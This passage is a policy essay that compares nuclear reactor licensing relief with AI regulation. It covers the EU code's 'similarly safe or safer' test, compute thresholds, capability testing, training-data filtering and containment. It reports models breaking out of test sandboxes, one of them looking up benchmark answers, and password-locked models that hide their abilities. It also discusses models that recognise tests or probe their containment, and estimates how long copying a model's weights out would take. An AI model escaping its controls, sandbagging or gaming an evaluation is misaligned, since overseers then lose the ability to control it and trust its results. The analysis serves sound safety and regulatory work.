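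The remaining recommendation in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) was that the NRC, as of June, still needed to check whether its efforts to hire and keep reviewers were working. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer full-time posts in direct work such as licensing in fiscal year 2026, mainly because of resignations. Fewer people could finish reviews faster by using better methods or by checking less, and the length of a review isn't enough to tell which.

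### Who pays for the evidence

The NRC charges applicants by the hour, but its fees are a small part of what a new design costs. Modern Power Systems reports that NuScale spent over 2 million labour hours preparing its application, about eight for every hour of the NRC's review. NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) says that most of the $800 million quoted as the price of licensing a gas-cooled reactor was for developing and testing the design.

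The public has paid for much of this evidence. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* attributes NuScale's approval to more than $400 million of federal funding for small modular reactors since 2014. Kairos and X-energy rely on the government's fuel tests, and TerraPower relies on evidence from a government reactor that ran for 30 years. Oklo's first design had the least evidence of this kind available, and it was the only one the NRC denied. A developer therefore has a good financial reason to choose a safety feature that someone else has already tested, even if a new one would be safer.

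Congress has also reduced the fees. Since October 2025, developers of advanced reactors have paid $148 an hour for certain work instead of the full rate, which was $318 at the time. For a review that took the average number of staff hours for past certifications, the discount would cut the bill for staff time from about $57 million to $27 million. Any reactor with significant improvements over older ones qualifies, so a developer doesn't have to show how much its inherent features reduce risk. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) covers the discount by excluding $19.4 million from the costs that the industry must repay.

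The same rule introduced caps on fees, effective 17 August 2026, which could help a small company that fears an open-ended bill. But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Public Comment on NRC’s Fee Schedules* (2026), responding to the draft, objected that the NRC had based the caps on past costs and hadn't identified funding for work above them. Federal employees can't legally spend money that Congress hasn't provided, so NRC staff might reject an application that looked likely to exceed its cap. If so, the most novel designs would be at greatest risk, because the cost of reviewing them is the hardest to estimate.

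### Who receives the relief

A developer pays for the safety evidence years before anyone can use the regulatory relief it supports. NuScale's first design would have allowed customers smaller crews and perhaps a smaller emergency zone, but nobody has built it. Even with an approved design, a customer needs its own permits or licence. Utility Dive reported when the second design was approved that this could take 30 months or more.

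An example with invented numbers shows how much the delay matters. Suppose better evidence costs a developer $200 million today and saves each plant $10 million a year in guards and operators for 60 years. If plants open in ten years and future savings are discounted at 7% a year, the saving at each plant is worth about $71 million today. The developer needs to sell three plants to recover its money if it can charge customers for the whole saving, or six if customers keep half.

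Competitors can benefit from licensing work they didn't pay for. NuScale had to persuade the NRC that a plant could do without safety-related power, and the next vendor can cite that decision. A general rule spreads the benefit further, as with the 2023 rule on emergency zones, which is open to companies that contributed nothing to the years of argument over NuScale's method. The public benefits when one company's work makes many plants easier to license, but companies have less reason to go first.

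Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) contrasts the NRC with the Federal Aviation Administration, which doesn't charge applicants for licensing. Public funding would ease the problem, but only slightly if it covered the review and not the developer's tests.

### Has the relief been large enough to change designs?

Fees alone are too small to determine what kind of reactor a company builds. In January 2023, UAMPS estimated that its planned 462 MW NuScale plant would cost about $9.3 billion. NuScale's forecast NRC fees were less than 1% of that. It spent half a billion dollars on the whole application, about 5% of the plant's estimated cost, but that spending would be spread across every plant it sold. Relief from equipment rules hasn't guaranteed a cheap plant either. The two AP1000s at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion, even though Westinghouse had avoided safety-related pumps and diesel generators.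 The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that sceptics question whether advanced reactors will be affordable.

The time a licensing review takes can matter more to a developer than its fees. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a company that must license and build one generation of reactors before it can sell the next, larger one. It could complete five generations between 2025 and 2050 if each took five years, but only three if each took eight. Their growth forecast is optimistic because it assumes that the number of customers keeps growing. They also thought shorter reviews would come mostly from better execution and less from new rules, so conventional designs could benefit too.

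Vendors' choices after their first reviews suggest that commercial pressure was stronger than the regulatory reward for staying small. NuScale raised the output of each module from 50 to 77 MW, and Oklo went from 1.5 MW to as much as 75 MW. Both gave up some of the safety advantage of a small core to sell more electricity from each reactor. NuScale kept its main regulatory relief because its cooling still worked without electrical power.

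Relief from requirements for large structures probably has more influence. X-energy keeps its cores narrow enough to cool themselves, so it can leave out a pressure-tight building at each of Long Mott's four reactors. Dow also needs a small emergency zone because its chemical works is next door. TerraPower's separate energy island lets it build the turbine and heat storage to ordinary industrial standards. The savings from these choices are hard to estimate because vendors rarely publish the cost of buildings they leave out.

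### What the accepted claims had in common

Kairos's claim for Hermes was unusually easy to check because it depended on a capped amount of radioactive material in the salt, measured failure rates for the fuel, and limits that operators can monitor. The cap also limits how much the salt can release if part of the analysis is wrong.

The AP1000 had as much radioactive material as any other large plant, so Westinghouse needed stronger evidence that the cooling would work. It used scale-model tests to measure the flow of water and find where the cooling would fail. Regulators credited the cooling for only 72 hours.

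Most of the contested claims were that something would not happen. Oklo argued that no credible accident would release radioactive material, and TerraPower still has to show that a violent core accident isn't credible. NuScale's critics doubted that its risk study had found every important accident. Experiments can measure how hot fuel gets before it fails, but they can't prove that a list of accidents is complete. No one can check by observation whether an accident happens once in a million years or once in 50,000.

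The NRC has sometimes accepted such a claim anyway, as when a low estimated risk helped NuScale leave the block valve's failure out of its safety analysis. NuScale's exemption for a restart after shutdown also relied on a very low estimated frequency, but it was easier to defend. The restart would be weak and the fuel had to survive it, so the consequences would be small even if the estimate were far too low.

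## The EU code's lighter treatment of "similarly safe or safer" AI models

The NRC reviewed Hermes 2 and NuScale's second design faster because its staff could concentrate on what had changed. The European Union applies similar reasoning to AI. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer can skip some checks on a new model by showing that it is no more dangerous than an accepted earlier one.

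### The code and its legal standing

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities. The Act describes these duties only in general terms, so independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which spells out one way to meet them. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk.

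*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and it promises signatories less paperwork than companies face if they prove compliance by other means. But following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

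The duties behind the code bind everyone. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### How a model qualifies

The test applies to each risk separately, so a model can qualify as similarly safe or safer for one risk but not for another. Every signatory has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

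The developer first needs a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions:

1. **History.** The model was on the market before 10 July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must also have received a report on it.
2. **Visibility.** The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code takes this for granted if the developer built the model, or has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training).
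3. **No contrary evidence.** The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A rival's model that is available only through the rival's own servers would rarely meet the condition on visibility. The developer then compares the new model with the reference model in three ways:

1. **Risk scenarios.** After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
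2. **Benchmark scores.** The new model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that are quick to run. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error, and small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. **Design.** The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

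The developer also has to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but the code doesn't say how wide.

The weakest part of the test is the date in the first list, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the code's standard. The NRC also measures advanced reactors against older plants, but it had licensed those plants. The EU's shortcut is still defensible for modest models, because a new model that is no more dangerous than those already available to the public does little extra harm. The shortcut also matters less as developers build models far more capable than those of mid-2025.

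### Which duties become lighter

| Subject | Usual duty | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk | No outside evaluation for a risk on which the model qualifies |
| Access after release | Outside evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No such access for that risk |
| Updates | The AI Office gets a new report on the developer's most capable models at least every six months | No six-monthly update if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
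| Publication | The developer publishes summaries of its reports and safety framework where this helps to assess or reduce risk | No summary of the model's report, and none of the framework if all the developer's models qualify |

Skipping outside evaluation probably saves the developer the most time and effort. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the developer would also have to find qualified evaluators and support their work. Relief from six-monthly updates helps less than it seems to, because that duty covers only a developer's most capable models. A small model is therefore usually exempt anyway while its larger reference model is still on sale.

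The developer still has to identify risks, run the benchmarks, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a report that justifies its claim on every criterion. But it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree, whereas NuScale and Kairos needed the NRC's approval before they could use any relief.

It's less clear how far developers can cut their own internal testing. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management group SaferAI, gave the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company had shown Opus to be safe and applied similar safeguards to the two smaller models, he said, it would have "very few specific things to do" on those two. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, which evaluates AI models, also allows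 "lighter-touch evaluations". The code mentions "reduced parts" of the full assessment and lets developers reuse earlier work that still applies, but its specific exemptions cover only the four subjects in the table.

A developer can lose this relief. If the reference model loses its status, for example because an incident casts doubt on its safety, the developer has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped. That is a long time to keep selling a model whose safety argument has lost its basis. The developer must still restrict or withdraw a model with unacceptable risks during those months, but the developer itself judges whether the risks have become unacceptable. If the developer changes the new model in a way that undermines the case that it is similarly safe, such as by giving it more tools, it must reassess the model before releasing the change.

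### An example with invented models

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model called Oak and plans to sell two smaller ones, Birch and Cedar. All three run on the company's own servers. Oak and Birch have a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but the company leaves the filter out of Cedar to make it cheaper to run.

| | Oak (reference) | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
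| General benchmark | 80% | 71% | 71% |
| Biology benchmark | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| Hacking benchmark | 55% | 41% | 41% |
| New risk scenarios | – | None | None |
| Filter on weapons requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qualifies for biological risk | – | Yes | No |
| Qualifies for cyberattack risk | – | Yes | Yes |

Cedar fails only the design comparison. Its scores are as low as Birch's, and the scenario is the same as for Oak, in which someone asks the model for help with a weapon. But Cedar lacks the filter, so it is more likely to help. Outside evaluators therefore have to test Cedar for biological risk, though not for cyberattacks. The benchmarks alone would have missed the problem because they measure a model's capabilities and not how well its safeguards work.

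Close scores are harder to judge. Suppose Birch had scored 61% on the biology benchmark and the benchmark had 400 questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points for each model and 3.4 for the difference between them, if the errors are independent. To be 95% confident that Birch is no better than Oak, the company would need Birch to score almost 6 points lower, so a one-point gap is far too small. Comparing the two models' answers question by question could reduce the error, as could a longer benchmark, although that would be less "light-weight".

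### Thresholds that measure size or use

Other AI rules use simpler measures to decide who has duties. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 10^23 FLOP as the EU's lower threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

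A common approximation for the training compute C of a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10^25 and crosses the line. If the developer replaced every dangerous text in the data with a harmless one of the same length, the figure wouldn't change. Extra safety training would even raise it slightly.

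A limit on compute is easy to check, like the 10-tonne fuel limit in the proposed Part 57. The fuel limit also restricts how much radioactive material a reactor can release. But limiting compute doesn't limit what a model can do, because better training methods get more capability from the same compute.

The EU threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested updating the threshold or also considering capabilities, and Campos reported that they had publicly favoured 10^26. They also wanted a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the presumption. The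 Act already lets a provider argue that its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. A safer design could earn the most relief through this provision.

The exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act depends on how an AI system is used. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, in which a system normally counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it only does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for a later assessment. A tool that sorts job applications by date could qualify, but not if it profiles the applicants. The exemption will matter little before December 2027 because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for such systems until then, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act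 from August 2* (2026).

The code separately exempts companies from its duty to secure a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This resembles Part 53's exemption from the sabotage rule, since both depend on how much an attacker could gain. But the code's exemption widens each time someone releases a stronger model for download, whether or not that release was safe.

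| Threshold | What it measures | Does a safer design help? |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute thresholds | Size of the training run | No, unless the provider successfully contests the presumption of systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Size of the training run and of the company | No |
| Article 6(3) | What the system is for | Only if the design narrows the system's task |
| Security exemption | Capability compared with downloadable models | No, only a weaker model helps |
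| "Similarly safe or safer" | Scenarios, scores and design compared with a reference | Partly |

The "similarly safe or safer" test is the only one of these that examines safeguards, but it mostly rewards similarity. A model that is far safer than its reference gets the same relief as one that is equally safe. A model can even fail because it is more capable in general. Suppose the company removes dangerous virology from a new model's training data. The new model then scores 20% in biology against Oak's 62%, but 85% on the general benchmark against Oak's 80%. The Future of Life Institute's edition requires scores no higher than the reference's on both general and risk-specific benchmarks, so the new model would probably fail even for biological risk. The version by Samwald and colleagues mentions only "relevant" benchmarks, so the company could argue that the general score doesn't matter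 here. One argument for the stricter wording is that a more capable model might help someone find and apply virology that it never saw in training.

### Criticism and known use

Most published criticism of the test concerns the benchmarks it relies on. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the EU's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies. They argue that these benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risks. A developer can reply that the code calls for relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks, and METR lists several built to test hacking, virology and self-replication. But METR also warns that benchmark scores don't clearly map to real-world harm. This matters less when comparing two similar models than when judging one alone, as long as the benchmarks cover the abilities that differ.

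A more basic problem is that the developer judges its own claim, and a successful claim removes the outside evaluators who might have found it wrong. NuScale's method for shrinking the emergency zone raised the same problem.

The AI Office can demand more evidence, but it has few people to examine it. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. That month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breakout from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which might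 expose a developer's false claim of similarity.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly relied on the provision. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used it, because a developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to publish a summary of its report.

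## What an AI regime could credit

The EU code lightens the duties on a model that resembles an accepted one, and leaves the developer to judge the resemblance. The reactor cases suggest a stricter test, which looks at the safety feature itself. A feature would earn credit if it met three conditions:

1. **It limits the harm when everything else fails.** The limit must hold even if every monitor and filter stops working and every operator makes a mistake.
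2. **Outsiders can measure the limit.** They shouldn't have to trust the developer's list of things that could go wrong.
3. **The developer knows what would void it.** Someone must also be able to tell when such a change has happened.

The cap on radioactive material in Hermes's salt does well on all three. Oklo's claim that no credible accident would release radioactive material did badly on the second, because the NRC would have had to trust Oklo's search for possible accidents.

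AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. In *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer could make about an advanced AI system:

- It is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it from causing one.
- It could cause one, but people can trust it not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

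The argument from inability is the closest to inherent safety. Control measures such as filters and monitors resemble active safety systems because they have to work at the right moment. Trust and advice can be good reasons for confidence, but neither limits the harm if that confidence is misplaced.

### Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A model that can't write a working cyberattack can't give one to a criminal, whether or not its filters work. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for a safety case based on this kind of inability in 2024. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker and chooses test tasks to represent each one. The developer then tests the model under conditions that bring out its best performance and shows that it still can't do the tasks well enough to help an attacker.

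This argument depends on measuring model capabilities accurately. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's evaluations of public models and say that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon on METR's software tasks was about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved nearly all the tasks.

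A developer claiming inability needs a low score, so it is less likely to run out of hard tasks. But low scores can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model with a horizon of 3 minutes may therefore need only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes. This is the kind of cliff edge that NuScale's zone method was meant to catch, and it would undermine any credit for staying just below it.

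The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time would barely change. If a regulator gave credit to models with a horizon below 8 hours, a developer would need to measure a horizon below 3.5 hours to allow for an error of that size. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, a factor of 2.3 is about eight months of progress.

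A model may also have abilities that ordinary tests don't reveal. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Retraining on a few good examples often made a model show its full ability without the password. Testers should therefore retrain a model before concluding that it lacks a capability. If the capability still doesn't appear, they have learned only that their methods failed to bring it out.

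### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can try to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first searched each document for terms linked to biological threats. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version, used for the last stage of training, relied on a small language model to identify and keep harmless documents that contained those terms. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

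They then attacked the models by retraining them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training.

Like the furnace tests on Hermes's fuel, this experiment measured how much stress the feature could take. But the stress was modest, since the attackers used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and a richer attacker could use more. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences they tried, including filtering combined with other safeguards, resisted an attack that used both supplied information and retraining.

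Filtering works better for some subjects than others. Facts about a particular virus may appear in a small set of documents, whereas hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Larger models may also be better at working out what the filter removed.

### How much credit Kimi K3.1 Pro deserves

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this approach on hacking in October 2026. It planned to release the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model so that anyone could download and run it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during training, though nobody had intended this. Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training and kept the general programming tasks.

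Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
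|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cancelled 9.5 points of a 57-point rise, about a sixth. An attacker might recover those points by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solved 81% of tasks in three attempts would solve about 89% in four and 94% in five. These figures are probably too high, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model might never solve some of them. But an attacker with a downloaded model can make as many attempts as its resources allow.

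The later training stages were also a poor place to filter. The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so the new model started with whatever K3 already knew. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the training data from the first document onward.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company didn't argue that K3.1 Pro was harmless, but said that it was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software. The point about defenders is fair, but the comparison with closed models is weaker because their developers can ban a user or add a safeguard after release, and Moonshot can't do either for downloaded copies. The UK's AI Security Institute,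 which tested the earlier K3, warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, according to The Decoder. A comparison with DeepSeek's open model would support Moonshot better, but if regulators accepted that argument, each release would justify another that was equally dangerous.

Under the three-part test, the filtering earns almost no regulatory relief for cyberattacks. It doesn't keep the harm low, and users can retrain the model without anyone noticing. Outsiders can test the released weights, but they can't check the 9.5-point effect unless Moonshot also gives them the unfiltered version. Moonshot does deserve recognition for measuring the model with and without filtering and publishing a result that wasn't very flattering. A regulator could require that comparison from any developer that claims credit for filtering.

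### Limiting what a model can reach

A developer can also restrict a model's connections without changing its abilities. To earn much credit, the restriction has to be outside the model, where the model's behaviour can't change it. Running the model on a computer without a network connection qualifies, but instructing it not to use the internet doesn't.

Software barriers fall somewhere in between. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment a month earlier. A sandbox is therefore more like a valve that can fail than a pipe left out of the design, and a developer should have to show how often it fails.

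Hardware can limit how fast a model can be copied out of a building, and anyone can calculate that limit. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If the only cable out of the building carried one megabyte a second, copying the whole model out would take 32 days, or 16 if each parameter were stored in half a byte. Like the AP1000's 72 hours, this delay gives people time to act, and it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

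But the cable limits only one kind of harm. Instructions for making a weapon might take a few kilobytes and pass through in a fraction of a second. A model could also persuade a person to do what it can't do itself. And the limit no longer applies if the developer publishes the weights, because users can connect their copies to anything.

### Models that answer without acting

Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the writing of the EU code's safety chapter, has proposed removing the hazard at its source. In February 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off. One part would generate theories to account for observations, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would report their uncertainty.

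If it worked, this would be the closest of the candidates to inherent safety as the IAEA defines it, because the designer would have eliminated a specific hazard. There is much less evidence for it than for filtering. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a large model is from having goals. Training for accurate answers might also produce unintended goals.

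Even if the model doesn't behave like an agent on its own, users could quite easily build one from it. A short program could query the model for the action that would best achieve some aim, carry out the answer and repeat. The design also does little to prevent misuse, because a truthful answer to a question about pathogens could be dangerous.

Bengio and his colleagues also suggested using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. In that role it would be an active safety system, and it might be a very good one, but it would have to give the right answer each time.

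### Proofs about components

Mathematical proof could provide firmer evidence than testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model. The verifier can produce a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

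Proofs about ordinary software have held up well. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed random programs to a range of compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a computer, and found errors in every one. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof for its central part. After about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong translations in that part, only errors in the parts without a proof.

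A safety proof needs a precise specification like a compiler's, and "don't help anyone to build a weapon" isn't one. The proof also doesn't cover effects that the world model leaves out, a weakness it shares with a probabilistic risk assessment. Proof is therefore more useful for a small component with a clear job, such as the software that controls whether a model's messages can leave a sandbox. A developer could combine the proof with a physical limit on connections, but the proof would still assume that the hardware works as described.

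### Matching the relief to the feature

Each of these features deals with some risks and leaves others alone, so the relief should be equally narrow:

| Feature | Relief it might earn | What should end the relief |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of a dangerous capability | Fewer outside tests for that risk | More training, new tools or better ways to draw out abilities |
| Dangerous material removed from training | Lighter filtering of questions on that subject | Retraining, or a search tool that supplies the material |
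| No tools or network access | Less monitoring for escape and independent cyberattacks | Any new connection, or publication of the weights |
| Non-agentic design | Fewer tests for loss of control, once someone can measure the property | Software that carries out the model's answers |
| Verified component | No repeat tests of that component | A change to its code, or to the hardware it runs on |

A developer that publishes its weights could get credit only for lack of capability and removal of material, since users control everything else. Even then, it should have to show a much larger safety margin before release, because it can't withdraw the model when the regulatory relief ends.

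### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Reactor designers can rely on physical laws that apply to every core, such as the one that governs decay heat. AI developers have no equivalent law for predicting how much a model will be able to do from what went into it. For example, K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same underlying model, but more training raised the score on Moonshot's hacking test from 33% to 81%.

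AI also lacks a common unit like the rem, which measures radiation dose. A regulator can compare a sodium fire with a leaking fuel pebble by calculating the dose from each, but a model's scores on hacking and biology tests don't share a scale. Neither score translates directly into harm, which also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

These gaps make a PRA hard to apply. A PRA depends on event frequencies staying fairly steady, but attackers change their methods as soon as one succeeds. It also depends on layers of protection failing more or less independently, and thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses. If a developer uses a second copy to monitor the first, both may miss the same thing.

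Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues defend the method in their 2025 paper, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. In their version, assessors work through a model's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This is a sensible way to find hazards and expose weak reasoning, but it doesn't produce figures firm enough for a cut-off like the one in NEI 18-04.

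History gives the comparison some support. Before the WASH-1400 risk study appeared in 1975, US regulators licensed dozens of power reactors by assuming a severe accident instead of calculating how often one would happen. AI regulators are in a similar position, which is a reason for them to start with the older method of bounding accidents before trying to calculate their frequencies.

The hardest objection to the comparison is that an AI model might react to its own safety systems, which a reactor doesn't do. A model might recognise a test and perform well for that reason, or look for gaps in its containment. Nuclear fuel in a furnace test and hot sodium in a guard vessel do neither. Users can also retrain an open model, whereas a reactor's owner needs permission for a major change.

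Part 53's sabotage rule accounts for intelligent adversaries by having owners assume that their guards fail and work out the worst that attackers could do. An AI developer could likewise assume that a model will try to escape and that its monitors will fail, then work out what it could reach. The result might be reassuring for a small model on an isolated computer. But nobody knows the upper limit for a very capable model with internet access, so a regulator would have no basis for giving credit.

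### A possible entry rule

An AI regime could combine a bounding accident with a fixed limit, as the proposed Part 57 does for microreactors. The following sketch covers cyberattacks and uses invented values. A developer would have to pass both tests to get lighter duties for that risk.

Under the fixed limit, the developer can have used no more than 10^26 FLOP to train the model, counting every stage since the first run. This is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Models between the two levels could earn relief by passing the other test, but larger models couldn't, whatever their score.

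In the bounding test, the developer gives outside testers the full model with every filter removed. The testers may retrain it with up to 1% of its original training compute, connect it to a search engine and hacking tools, and let it attempt each task many times. The model passes if the testers can be 95% confident that it would solve fewer than 10% of similar tasks.

To show with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below 10%, the model could solve at most four of 100 test tasks. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have a 2.4% chance of solving four or fewer, but a 5.8% chance of solving five or fewer, which is above the 5% limit. The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of real attacks, so the regulator would have to choose them carefully and keep them secret. The allowance for retraining is far more demanding than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used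 less than 0.1% of the original training compute.

K3.1 Pro and K3 would fail the bounding test even without retraining. Many small models and some larger ones built for narrow purposes might pass.

The fixed limit guards against anything the bounding test misses, such as a hidden ability. Like the EU's compute threshold, it would become looser as training methods improved, so the regulator would have to lower it over time. A developer could also train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one (distillation). The Decoder reports that a US official accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. The rule could also count the larger model's compute, but that would be hard to check when a rival owns the larger model.

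For a model on the developer's own servers, the relief would end after a set period, perhaps six months, or as soon as the developer trained the model further or added tools. An open model can't have an expiry date, so the regulator could lower the pass mark from 10% to, say, 2%.

### Who would check, and how this fits Amodei's proposals

The developer shouldn't be the judge of its own claim, as it largely is under the EU code. Government bodies could do some of the evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, has published results for an earlier Kimi model on two hacking benchmarks, and the British institute has tested K3. Open weights make this easier because testers don't need the developer's permission. Testers of a closed model need the developer to give them access, and even then the public may not be able to judge the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic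 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

That reason is legitimate, and the NRC also lets NuScale keep an important earthquake value confidential. But the NRC saw the value and could refuse approval, while METR could only publish its conclusions. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Anthropic's comparison of outside evaluators with bank regulators, arguing that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

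Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed legislation that would supply some of this power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for frontier AI companies, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
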